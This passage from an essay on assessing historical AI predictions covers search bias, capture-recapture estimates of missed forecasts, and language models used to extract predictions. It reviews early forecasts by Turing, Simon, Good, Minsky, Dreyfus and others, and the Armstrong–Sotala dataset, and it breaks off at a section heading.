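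For older periods the searcher depends on keywords, but the people who made predictions used different terms. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* prints six well-known statements dated between 1958 and 1988. Their terms include "a digital computer", "machines", "an ultraintelligent machine", "artificial intelligence", "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" and "computers with humanlike abilities". Only one of the six sentences contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and only one, a different one, contains a year in figures, so a search for sentences with both would find none.

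Searching for "machine" or "computer" would catch five of the six, but in a newspaper archive it would also return job advertisements and articles about sewing machines. Searching whole articles instead of sentences catches more predictions but leaves more to read. Terms such as "will" and "within" tend to find predictions that something would happen, so the searcher should add "never", "impossible" and "no machine" to find predictions that it would not. The software that turns scanned newspaper pages into text misreads worn type and words split across lines, so a search can miss a prediction that contains the right term.

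A searcher can measure these losses by reading a few issues in full. If reading turns up 40 predictions and a keyword search finds 25 of them, the search misses about three in eight. It is worth grading all 40 to check whether the search finds right and wrong predictions at different rates, because only then do the misses distort the hit rate.

The subject terms used in a search can also change the hit rate. A review of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, judged about 45% accurate, according to Karnofsky. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) notes that the same review found about 80% accuracy for computers and communications and less than 50% for every other field. The 2018 study also suggests that predictions about gathering and processing information tend to be more accurate than others. Adding "transport"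 or "energy" to the search terms could therefore lower the hit rate even if the forecasters were just as skilled.

Written rules at least let other people see what the search left out. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of research on extrapolating technological trends, narrowed its search to 327 articles and checked the full text of each against three criteria: the article had to describe its forecasting technique, present its data, and test the technique on data held back for the purpose. Only 25 articles passed. A second author independently checked those 25, which would reveal any wrongly included articles but not any wrongly excluded among the other 302. The third criterion may also bias the sample toward successful techniques, since researchers whose technique failed its test had less reason to publish.

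### Fixing the frame before grading

Arb's results show how much a grader can change a score by choosing which predictions to count after seeing the outcomes. Asimov's hit rate is 44%, 48%, 73% or 83%, depending on that choice. Someone who wanted to praise him could quote five hits out of six and give good reasons for counting only difficult, dated claims about technology. Heinlein scores zero under the same restriction. Karnofsky published all four sets of figures and linked to the underlying predictions, so readers can see how each restriction changes the scores. If he had published only one set, they would have had to trust that he chose it before seeing the results.

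A less obvious way to bias the record is to choose when to stop adding search terms. A searcher who finds the first results embarrassing for the field may try more phrases and stop when the numbers look reasonable. Even if each added phrase is sensible, the decision to stop depended on the score. A grader should therefore publish the people or publications, the dates, the search terms, the entry rules and the stopping point before grading anything. Luu read Kaku's book from the beginning until somewhere in the middle to avoid cherry-picking, but naming the last page in advance would have been even safer.

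Search terms are rarely right at first, so it makes sense to test and improve them on a year that won't be graded, then keep them unchanged for the years that will. Predictions found later by accident can go on a separate list with its own hit rate. Adding them to the main list would bring back the bias toward famous predictions, because people mostly come across predictions that somebody chose to quote.

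### Letting software extract predictions

Much of Arb's work was repetitive, and Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting group, tested whether language models could do part of it. He used a single article by Asimov from the Toronto Star, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. Spicer reports in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the model produced 15 entries, which together matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and added none that Arb had missed. The four the model missed were about a fall in fertility, policies to reduce fertility, a space station and a return to the Moon. Spicer suspects that the model excluded the fertility predictions as unrelated to technology and merged the other two with similar entries about space.

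The model gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10 matched predictions, on a scale of 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous and 2 for right. Spicer had adjusted the prompt a few times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement on a new article might be lower. He reported a single run that he considered representative, but results varied between runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, extracted between 12 and 17.

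Newer models may be more consistent, but anyone using one should still run it several times and publish how much the results vary. One remedy for the variation is to pool the entries from all the runs and have a person remove the duplicates and the entries that are not predictions. Collecting the texts would still take the most time. It took Arb about five of its eight person-weeks, and Spicer did not try to automate it.

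Spicer then tried a text about AI, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which describes each year from 2022 on. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) reports that Spicer found 33 predictions for 2022 to 2024 by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini produced 29 entries, and he accepted 23 of them. Two of the 23 were predictions he had missed, including one in an aside that contained the word "predict". One of the model's errors was attaching the year 2030 to a prediction about Taiwan, although the original passage didn't give that date.

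Six of the model's 29 entries were therefore not valid. In a database of thousands, nobody is likely to check each entry, and false ones can raise the hit rate. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, describes a public database that uses AI to track tens of thousands of predictions over many decades. He was surprised to be its highest-ranked individual, and he advises readers to treat the numbers with caution because some of what the AI marks as predictions seems to be about current events. A true remark about the present easily counts as a hit if it is entered as a prediction. Luu made a similar complaint about Arb's human-made list, which credits Asimov with a correct prediction for a series of questions about computers in sport.

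The archive adds to the problem by ranking people by Wilson score, which usually means the lower end of a confidence interval around a person's hit rate, so people with few predictions rank lower. Someone with 23 hits out of 23 gets about 86%, while someone with 184 out of 200 gets about 87% and ranks higher. This is a reasonable way to allow for luck, but a commentator whose remarks about current events enter the database ranks higher both because those remarks raise the hit rate and because they add to the number of predictions.

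Choosing whose predictions to examine remains a problem, however good the software is. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, Spicer asked readers whose record he should examine next, and their suggestions included Napoleon, Nixon, Einstein and Oppenheimer. Another reader wanted a big database with the exact wording of each statement, "or at least some large random sample".

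### Estimating what two searches missed

Even a careful search misses some predictions, but comparing it with another search can show roughly how many. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose that one searcher finds 60 predictions, another finds 50 in the same frame, and 20 are on both lists. The second searcher has found 20 of the first searcher's 60, or one third. If the searches were independent, the second searcher should also have found about a third of all the predictions there are, so the 50 represent a total of about 150. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of shared entries,

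estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

Together the searchers found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different predictions, which leaves about 60 unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 110 to 185, which would leave about 20 to 95 unfound.

Independence is a strong assumption here, and famous quotations violate it. Any two people looking for old predictions about AI will find Herbert Simon's twenty-year prediction. Suppose 12 of the 20 shared entries are famous quotations like this one. That leaves 48 obscure predictions on one list and 38 on the other, with only 8 in common. The estimate for the obscure ones is 48 × 38 / 8 = 228, and adding back the 12 famous ones gives 240. The estimated number still unfound rises from 60 to 150, with the same two lists.

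The famous entries made each searcher look more thorough than they were. More generally, let p be a prediction's chance of being found by the first searcher and q its chance of being found by the second. The simple formula then gives, on average, roughly

true total × (average p × average q) / average of (p × q)

When the same predictions are easy for both searchers to find, the searches share more entries than they would if they were independent. The number of shared entries is the denominator, so the estimate comes out too low. If all 20 shared entries were famous, the two searches would have no obscure predictions in common, and the formula would give no finite estimate of how many obscure ones exist. A searcher can reduce the error by leaving out predictions that modern books and articles already quote and making the estimate from the rest.

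Grading adds another use for the method. If the searchers grade everything they found, they can make separate estimates for right and wrong predictions. The same lists of 60 and 50 might divide like this:

| | First list | Second list | On both | Found in all | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 150 |

The hit rate among the predictions found is 40 out of 90, or 44%. The estimated hit rate for the whole frame is lower, at 50 out of 200, or 25%, because the searchers found four fifths of the right predictions but only a third of the wrong ones. These shares are the a and b of the formula for selective memory, at least for predictions that survive in the archive. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on five shared entries, but it indicates that the hit rate among the predictions found is too high.

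In Kokotajlo's scenario, Spicer found 33 predictions and accepted 23 of the model's, and 21 were on both lists. The formula gives 33 × 23 / 21, or about 36. The two lists together contain 35, which implies that they missed about one. But Spicer had tried several ways of running the model and kept the one whose count came closest to his own, and he also decided which of its entries were valid. If he and the model both overlook a certain kind of implicit prediction, comparing their lists will not reveal it.

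The estimate can also be too high. This happens if one person searches newspapers and another searches technical journals, because they will share few entries after looking in different places. It also happens if they fail to recognise two wordings of one statement as a match. Both should therefore search the same material, using search terms they chose separately, and agree beforehand on what counts as a duplicate.

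The method also cannot count predictions that neither searcher could have found. Two independent searches of Arb's 475 files might give an almost exact count of the predictions in them, but would not estimate how many there are in the other two-thirds of what Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein wrote.

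## What the early AI researchers predicted

The predictions people quote most often against AI date from 1950 to about 1975. Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype in 1956–1973 and thinks some of the earliest researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. But after tracking down many of the original predictions, he concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. Checking a quotation against its source can correct its date or how we read it, and can turn up critics whom the usual lists leave out.

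### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer, with a storage capacity of about 10⁹, to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes of questioning.

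Armstrong and colleagues shorten this to the prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000. The short version omits that Turing's machine needed only to mislead three interrogators in ten for five minutes, so a reader might picture a harder test, such as the one in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, with its two-hour interviews. No program is known to have met even Turing's standard by 2000, although he was right about the hardware. If his 10⁹ means binary digits, it is about 125 megabytes, less than ordinary home computers could store by the end of the century.

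Turing wrote only that by about 2000 it would be possible to program a computer to play the imitation game well, so a small enough program written today could still show that the computers of 2000 were capable of it. But on that reading the prediction could never be proved wrong, so a grader should mark it as a miss and note the wording.

Turing made a second forecast a few lines later. He believed that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A grader would need a survey of educated people from around 2000 to settle this. Turing added that conjectures do no harm as long as readers can tell them from proved facts. A scientist who believes that will probably leave more predictions on record than one who keeps guesses private.

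The 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College introduced the term "artificial intelligence". In their 1955 proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for ten men to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They predicted only "a significant advance" in "one or more of these problems" if a carefully selected group worked together for a summer. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, because all these tasks proved much harder than the organisers had claimed. But the organisers did not predict that they would solve the problem of language in a summer, so their failure to do so should not count against them.

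McCarthy may have hoped for more than the proposal promised. In 2006 he said the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. That is useful evidence of what he expected, but a grader can't count a recollection from fifty years later as a prediction from 1955.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Herbert Simon announced his ten-year predictions on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. According to a note to the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Simon gave the talk, but its content was joint work with Allen Newell. A grader should therefore list the predictions under both names, but enter each only once when counting by statement.

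In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or statements about programs. The last three are hard to grade, because someone has to decide which theorems are important and which critics count. The chess prediction is much clearer, and it was wrong. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

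Simon and Newell attached a condition to their chess prediction, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In 1967 no program played well enough for the rules to matter, though on a strict reading the prediction could be considered void if the chess authorities would have turned a computer away.

Some early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intelligence, according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. For them, predicting when a computer would become chess champion was nearly the same as predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Deep Blue refuted the belief by winning without general intelligence, so a grader should treat the two predictions separately.

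Sources date the chess prediction differently. Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online list of failed predictions, uses the year of publication, 1958, which makes the prediction due in 1968. A recollection in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* places it in a 1956 inaugural address as president of the society. The computer came thirty years late, so the prediction failed whichever of these dates is used, but an error of a year or two could change the verdict on a prediction with a narrower margin.

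In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon gave the reference, called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology", and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Armstrong and colleagues advise graders to consider only what a forecaster wrote at the time, because people tend to misremember their past predictions as correct. By that rule, Simon's later opinion of his own record doesn't count, whether favorable or not.

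The talk gave no date for its claim that machines would match the range of the human mind, but readers can easily apply the ten-year limit to that claim too. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) describes the whole talk in terms of the extreme changes its authors expected within about ten years.

Lists that include the chess prediction usually leave out the reply it provoked. The journal received a letter from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, on 20 March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) sarcastically proposed a "Principle of Optimism" for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions". In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized him as calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible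 and sensationalist. If that summary is fair, Bellman was himself predicting that their predictions would fail, and he was right at least about chess.

Simon's other famous sentence, about machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", comes from 1960. The *Herbert A. Simon* entry in Boys Who Cried AI dates it to 1965, citing a book of that year, and so moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. The entry also omits the opening words, "Technologically, as I have argued earlier". Simon was contrasting what machines would be able to do with what it would be economical to have them do.

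In the surrounding passage, Simon argues that comparative advantage will divide the work between people and machines. Suppose a machine keeps accounts ten times as fast as a person and operates a digger twice as fast. As long as machines are scarce or expensive, they should do the accounts and people should operate the diggers, even though the machines are faster at both. Simon expected people in 1980 to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

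Muehlhauser thinks this makes it less clear that Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. His argument is not very strong, because comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines can do everything better. But the passage does show that Simon did not expect machines to have taken over all work by 1980. A fair grader would separately record his prediction about capability, which was wrong, and his much safer prediction about employment, which held up in that people still did those jobs in 1980.

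### I. J. Good changes his mind

The British mathematician I. J. Good predicted more than once when machines would begin to design better machines than people could, a process he called an "explosion". Muehlhauser traced four statements. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted the explosion for 1978, at a cost of $10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0, or about $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected such a machine in "c. 1994 ± 10".

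Good's central date moved about fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970. Part of the change may be due to the definition, since a useful artificial brain is less capable than an ultraintelligent machine. But in 1962 Good had already predicted an intelligence explosion in 1978, so he also seems to have become less optimistic.

Good's 1959 guess of twenty years applies only if the work succeeds within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. The guess can no longer be a hit. If an artificial brain arrives by 2059, his date was too early, and if none does, the condition fails and the guess is void. Under AI Impacts' coding rule, the statement might not commit him to human-level AI before 2059. For example, if he gave success within a hundred years a probability of 55%, and expected it by 1989 in five out of six of those cases, his probability of an artificial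 brain by 1989 would be only 46%.

All four dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. As with Kurzweil's changed dates, every statement should stay on the list, but the four failures are not independent.

### Minsky and the Life quotation

In 1961 Minsky wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this impossible to grade, because he would have been right whatever happened. He died in 2016, so a grader who overlooked "may" would record a miss. But in 1967 he said he was "convinced" that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction came due between 1992 and 1997, and it was wrong.

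At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky also offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed, and could eventually read handwriting faster too. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The bets had no deadline. Like Turing's forecast, they concerned what a machine could do with the right program.

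The quotation that makes Minsky look most reckless appeared in Life magazine in November 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) has him saying "with quiet certitude" that it would take "from three to eight years" to build a machine as intelligent as an average human being. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then start educating itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

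Minsky denied having said it. Daniel Crevier wrote in a 1993 history, which Muehlhauser cites, that Minsky objected vehemently when he saw the article and issued a letter denouncing it. Pamela McCorduck also mentions a long rebuttal in her history, and Minsky himself called the quotation "made up" in a book published in 1997. A denial from 1970 would be better evidence than one from 1997, because the prediction had not yet failed and he had less reason to disown it. But only later accounts date the denial to 1970, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

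The rest of the article gives reason to doubt Darrach's accuracy. He misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". He says the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Crevier says it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, told McCorduck that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because it was changing computer systems during his visit.

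Darrach nevertheless describes following the robot down a corridor and watching it push a ramp up to a platform, drive up, and push off a block. *Shakey*, a history of the robot, has pictures of it performing that task in October 1969, so Darrach did not invent the task. He may have seen a film of it, or heard about it, and written it up as something he had witnessed. He was clearly an unreliable reporter, but Raphael's complaint is only indirect evidence about what Minsky told Darrach, because Raphael worked in California and Minsky in Massachusetts.

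Minsky later said that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take "from four to four hundred years". But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky quoting the line before 1981, or of McCarthy saying anything like it before 1977. The 1967 prediction dates from much closer to 1970, and its "within a generation" is far longer than eight years but far more definite than four to four hundred.

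Minsky might also have said the words as a joke over lunch, even though they were printed as a statement of quiet certitude. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks.

A historian should enter the quotation as Darrach's report of Minsky, due in 1978, mark it as disputed, and leave it out of Minsky's main hit rate, with a note on what including it would change. His hit rate for firm predictions about general AI is zero either way, but including the quotation doubles the number of misses and cuts his shortest horizon from about thirty years to eight. A study of what magazines told the public should count it in full, under Darrach's name. Armstrong and colleagues do something similar when they cite Darrach, not Minsky, for the view that AI was just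 around the corner. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* lists it as his failed prediction and doesn't mention the denial.

The article contains other predictions that hardly anyone quotes. Darrach writes that many other researchers thought Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. That remark implies a deadline of 1985, but Darrach doesn't say who made it or how many people did. He predicts that the chess program Mac Hack will probably beat the masters in four or five years, but it did not. He also reports that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". The well-known remark that machines might keep us as pets comes from the same article, so anyone who rejects the three-to-eight-year quotation as unreliable should be equally wary of the pets remark.

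### Cautious voices

At the 1961 panel discussion, Claude Shannon described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had placed many of the scientists working with computers. At one end were those who saw a computer as a glorified slide rule, and at the other were those who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly towards the second group. Shannon placed Pierce close to the centre, and McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false". A list that includes only Simon and Minsky represents only the second group.

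Shannon, the founder of information theory, made more measured predictions than his fellow organisers of the Dartmouth project. In 1961 he thought it almost certain that new components would shrink circuits within a decade about as much as the transistor had, and integrated circuits did so. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming (programs that use rules of thumb) over the next ten or twenty years. He didn't expect spectacular results in that time from imitating networks of nerve cells, unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough, and he was broadly right about this too. He thought that if machines ever became cleverer than people and took over, it would be a long way off.

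Shannon also suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single component has an easily described job. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, although they run as programs on ordinary digital hardware. He said only that such machines "may" be necessary, so he should get credit for insight, but the suggestion should not be counted as a correct prediction.

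J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, is harder to classify because his own forecast committed him to very little. In 1960 he argued that people and computers would work together for some time before machines could think on their own. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that AI would not do much thinking "of military significance" by itself until 1980. He said this would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The study group's date was as early as Simon's, but Licklider's own range runs from 1975 to 2465.

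McCarthy's range is just as wide. In 1977 he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take "five to 500 years". Armstrong's midpoint rule turns this into a prediction for 2229, which would make McCarthy look like an extreme pessimist. But the range suggests that he was thinking in multiples. The midpoint on that scale is 50 years, which gives 2027. McCarthy gave neither date, so it would be better to record only the range.

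It is also unclear whether McCarthy was so cautious earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. From this and McCarthy's later recollections, Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy was about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky in the early years. A goal reported by someone else 25 years later is weak evidence of a prediction, but a good reason not to list McCarthy as an early sceptic.

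The librarian Mortimer Taube published a book attacking AI in 1961. He argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why machines could not be. Taube also argued that computers could never translate, because words in different languages don't match one to one, so translation requires intuition, which computers can't have. For a few years the evidence seemed to support him. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to do so soon. Computers later became able to translate, which refuted his claim that they never could.

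Muehlhauser thinks he could easily have been swept up in the excitement at the time if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of serious study, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He was guessing, and he already knew how things had turned out.

### What Dreyfus got right

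In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He saw a pattern in AI research in which early success led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way. He expected this because people use context to understand ambiguous language and recognise objects by unconscious processes. The programs of the day followed explicit rules, and nobody knew how to write rules for either ability.

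By the early to mid-1970s, most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree, but point out that people in 1965 had little reason to trust an outsider over the experts who had organised the Dartmouth project.

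Dreyfus also made broader claims, and these fared badly. He thought the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". He concluded that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to think of "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues observe that by 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess, win at the quiz show Jeopardy! and translate most passages understandably. They add that he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified. The AI systems that have since gone much further also run on digital computers.

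Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that such achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this under the same rule that excludes Simon's praise for his own predictions. Muehlhauser's defence is better because it relies on the 1965 text. Dreyfus often writes there that something is impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere in it he makes clear that he means a computer programmed with the rule-based techniques of the time. Graders should use such evidence because it shows what his words meant when he wrote them.

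This narrower meaning still doesn't justify the advice to look beyond digital machines altogether. The simplest solution is to give Dreyfus two entries, a hit for his criticism of 1960s methods and a miss for the limits he put on digital computers, so that neither his admirers nor his critics can use one result to dismiss the other.

### Researchers who named no date

Most early AI papers are about a particular program or problem and contain no prediction of when human-level AI will arrive. Muehlhauser's suggestion that the silent majority may have been sceptical is plausible, but a grader can't count silence as a sceptical prediction. A sceptic might have left out a date because the idea seemed too remote to discuss, but an optimist might also have left it out because it was irrelevant to the paper or an editor would have cut it. Many authors may have had no opinion.

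Suppose a conference volume has 100 authors. Five of them predict human-level AI within twenty years, and it doesn't arrive. If a grader counts the other authors' silence as doubt, 95 of the 100 were right, but if the grader counts it as agreement, none were. Grading only the five who made predictions gives a score of zero out of five, which is correct for them but doesn't show what the other 95 expected. A survey would have helped, but the earliest one Muehlhauser found dates from 1972.

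Some doubts were recorded only later. The person who misdated the chess prediction on the Chess Programming Wiki remembers laughing at it because they knew too much about chess. That sounds like a correct private forecast, but the person recalled it long afterwards and got the year wrong. The reasons for not giving a date may also have changed over time. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because earlier optimism had embarrassed the field. A researcher who named no date in 1978 may have been trying not to repeat that mistake, but this would not explain why a researcher named no date in 1958.

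### The predictions and their sources

In the table below, reliability rates the evidence that the person made the claim. "High" means the speaker's own published words, "medium" a report by someone else, and "low" an anonymous remark or a quotation that the speaker denied. The wording for Good, Shannon, McCarthy and Minsky's own statements follows Muehlhauser's transcriptions. These are probably accurate, but his copy of the Life quotation has "will be able to educate itself" where the magazine printed "will begin to educate itself".

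| Speaker | Year | Claim | Date named | Outcome | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Interrogators identify a computer correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Miss | High |
| Turing | 1950 | One can speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted" | End of the century | Unclear | High |
| Dartmouth organisers | 1955 | "A significant advance" in at least one problem if a chosen group works for a summer | Summer 1956 | Unclear | High |
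| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it" | 1967 | Miss; happened in 1997 | High |
| Bellman | 1958 | Simon and Newell's predictions are incorrect | 1967, by implication | Right about chess | Medium; his opponents' summary |
| Good | 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain", if it comes within 100 years | About 1972–1989 | Miss or void | High |
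| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Miss | High |
| Air Force study group | 1960 | AI will not do much thinking "of military significance" alone before this date | 1980 | Unclear | Medium; reported by Licklider |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | Not gradable | High |
| Shannon | 1961 | New components will shrink circuits as much as the transistor did | 1971 | Hit | High |
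| Taube | 1961 | Computers lack the intuition that translation requires | None | Miss | Medium; Muehlhauser's summary |
| Good | 1962 | Machines will design better machines, causing an "explosive development in science" | 1978 | Miss | High |
| Shannon | 1963 | No spectacular results from simulating nerve cells without a breakthrough in neurophysiology | 1973–1983 | Hit | High |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen | High |
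| Dreyfus | 1965 | The optimism about 1960s methods will fade | None | Hit | High |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Intelligent machines will require "non-digital automata" | "In the long run" | Miss | High |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Miss | High |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Miss | High |
| Minsky, according to Darrach | 1970 | A machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1973–1978 | Miss | Low; Minsky denied it |
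| Unnamed researchers, according to Darrach | 1970 | The same machine, but "give us 15 years" | 1985 | Miss | Low |
| McCarthy | 1977 | AI will take "five to 500 years" | 1982–2477 | Not due until 2477 | Medium; quoted in an article |

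## The Armstrong–Sotala dataset and its errors

Checking famous quotations one at a time can't show how forecasters did as a group, so people often use a collection of predictions that Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and gathered 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. According to Armstrong, Kaj Sotala categorised them. Armstrong himself reduced each timeline to a single year.

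Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 analysis is the source of two popular claims, that AI experts predict no better than anyone else and that they always expect AI to be 15 to 25 years away. The first claim came from a misread spreadsheet column. The second has some support, but most of that support comes from a few groups of people who made their predictions within about twenty years of one another.

### What the 2012 paper found

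Armstrong and Sotala had theoretical reasons to expect experts to do badly. Research on expert judgement suggests that people do well at tasks they repeat often and can break into parts, especially if they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI get no feedback of this kind, because nobody has built it. The only condition clearly in the forecasters' favour was that everyone expects some errors.

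Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between "grind", which takes hard work and money, and "insight", which takes ideas that nobody has had yet. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind will take, but not how long insight will take. Many authors in the collection argued that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain on some measure, such as operations per second. This treats AI as grind, but they often gave no argument that new ideas were unnecessary.

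Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and seven of the 95 predicted dates fell after 2100. If two predictions are fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more, so many of the individual predictions must be poor. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts this but notes that the predictions may still be informative together.

Armstrong and Sotala divided the predictions into 62 by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts". They reported that 21 of the 62 (34%) and 13 of the 33 (39%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed, most of them from before the "AI winter", a slump they placed in the eighties and nineties. The horizons of the failed predictions looked much like those of the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of adding anything, and that recent predictions could well suffer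 from the same errors as the failed ones.

Even if every label and date is right, only 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fall in the most common range, 16 to 25 years.

### Predicting AI before one's own death

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the predictions. The predicted date fell within five years of that estimate in 12 cases (22%) and outside that range in the other 43, so they rejected the law.

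Twelve matches are no sign of wishful thinking about death, because a similar number could arise without it. If the 55 dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the forecaster's expected death to thirty years after it, an eleven-year window in the middle would contain about 18% of them, or ten. The expected number would be lower if some of the real dates were further out. But a habit of predicting AI in twenty years would also produce some matches, because a 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 and says "in twenty years" fits the law exactly.

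AI Impacts looked instead at forecasters' ages. If people expected AI around the time of their own death, a 30-year-old might predict it in fifty years and a 70-year-old in ten, so age and horizon would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. In a sample this small, a few extreme dates can hide a weak relationship, but probably not one as strong as the law implies.

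### The "expert" column

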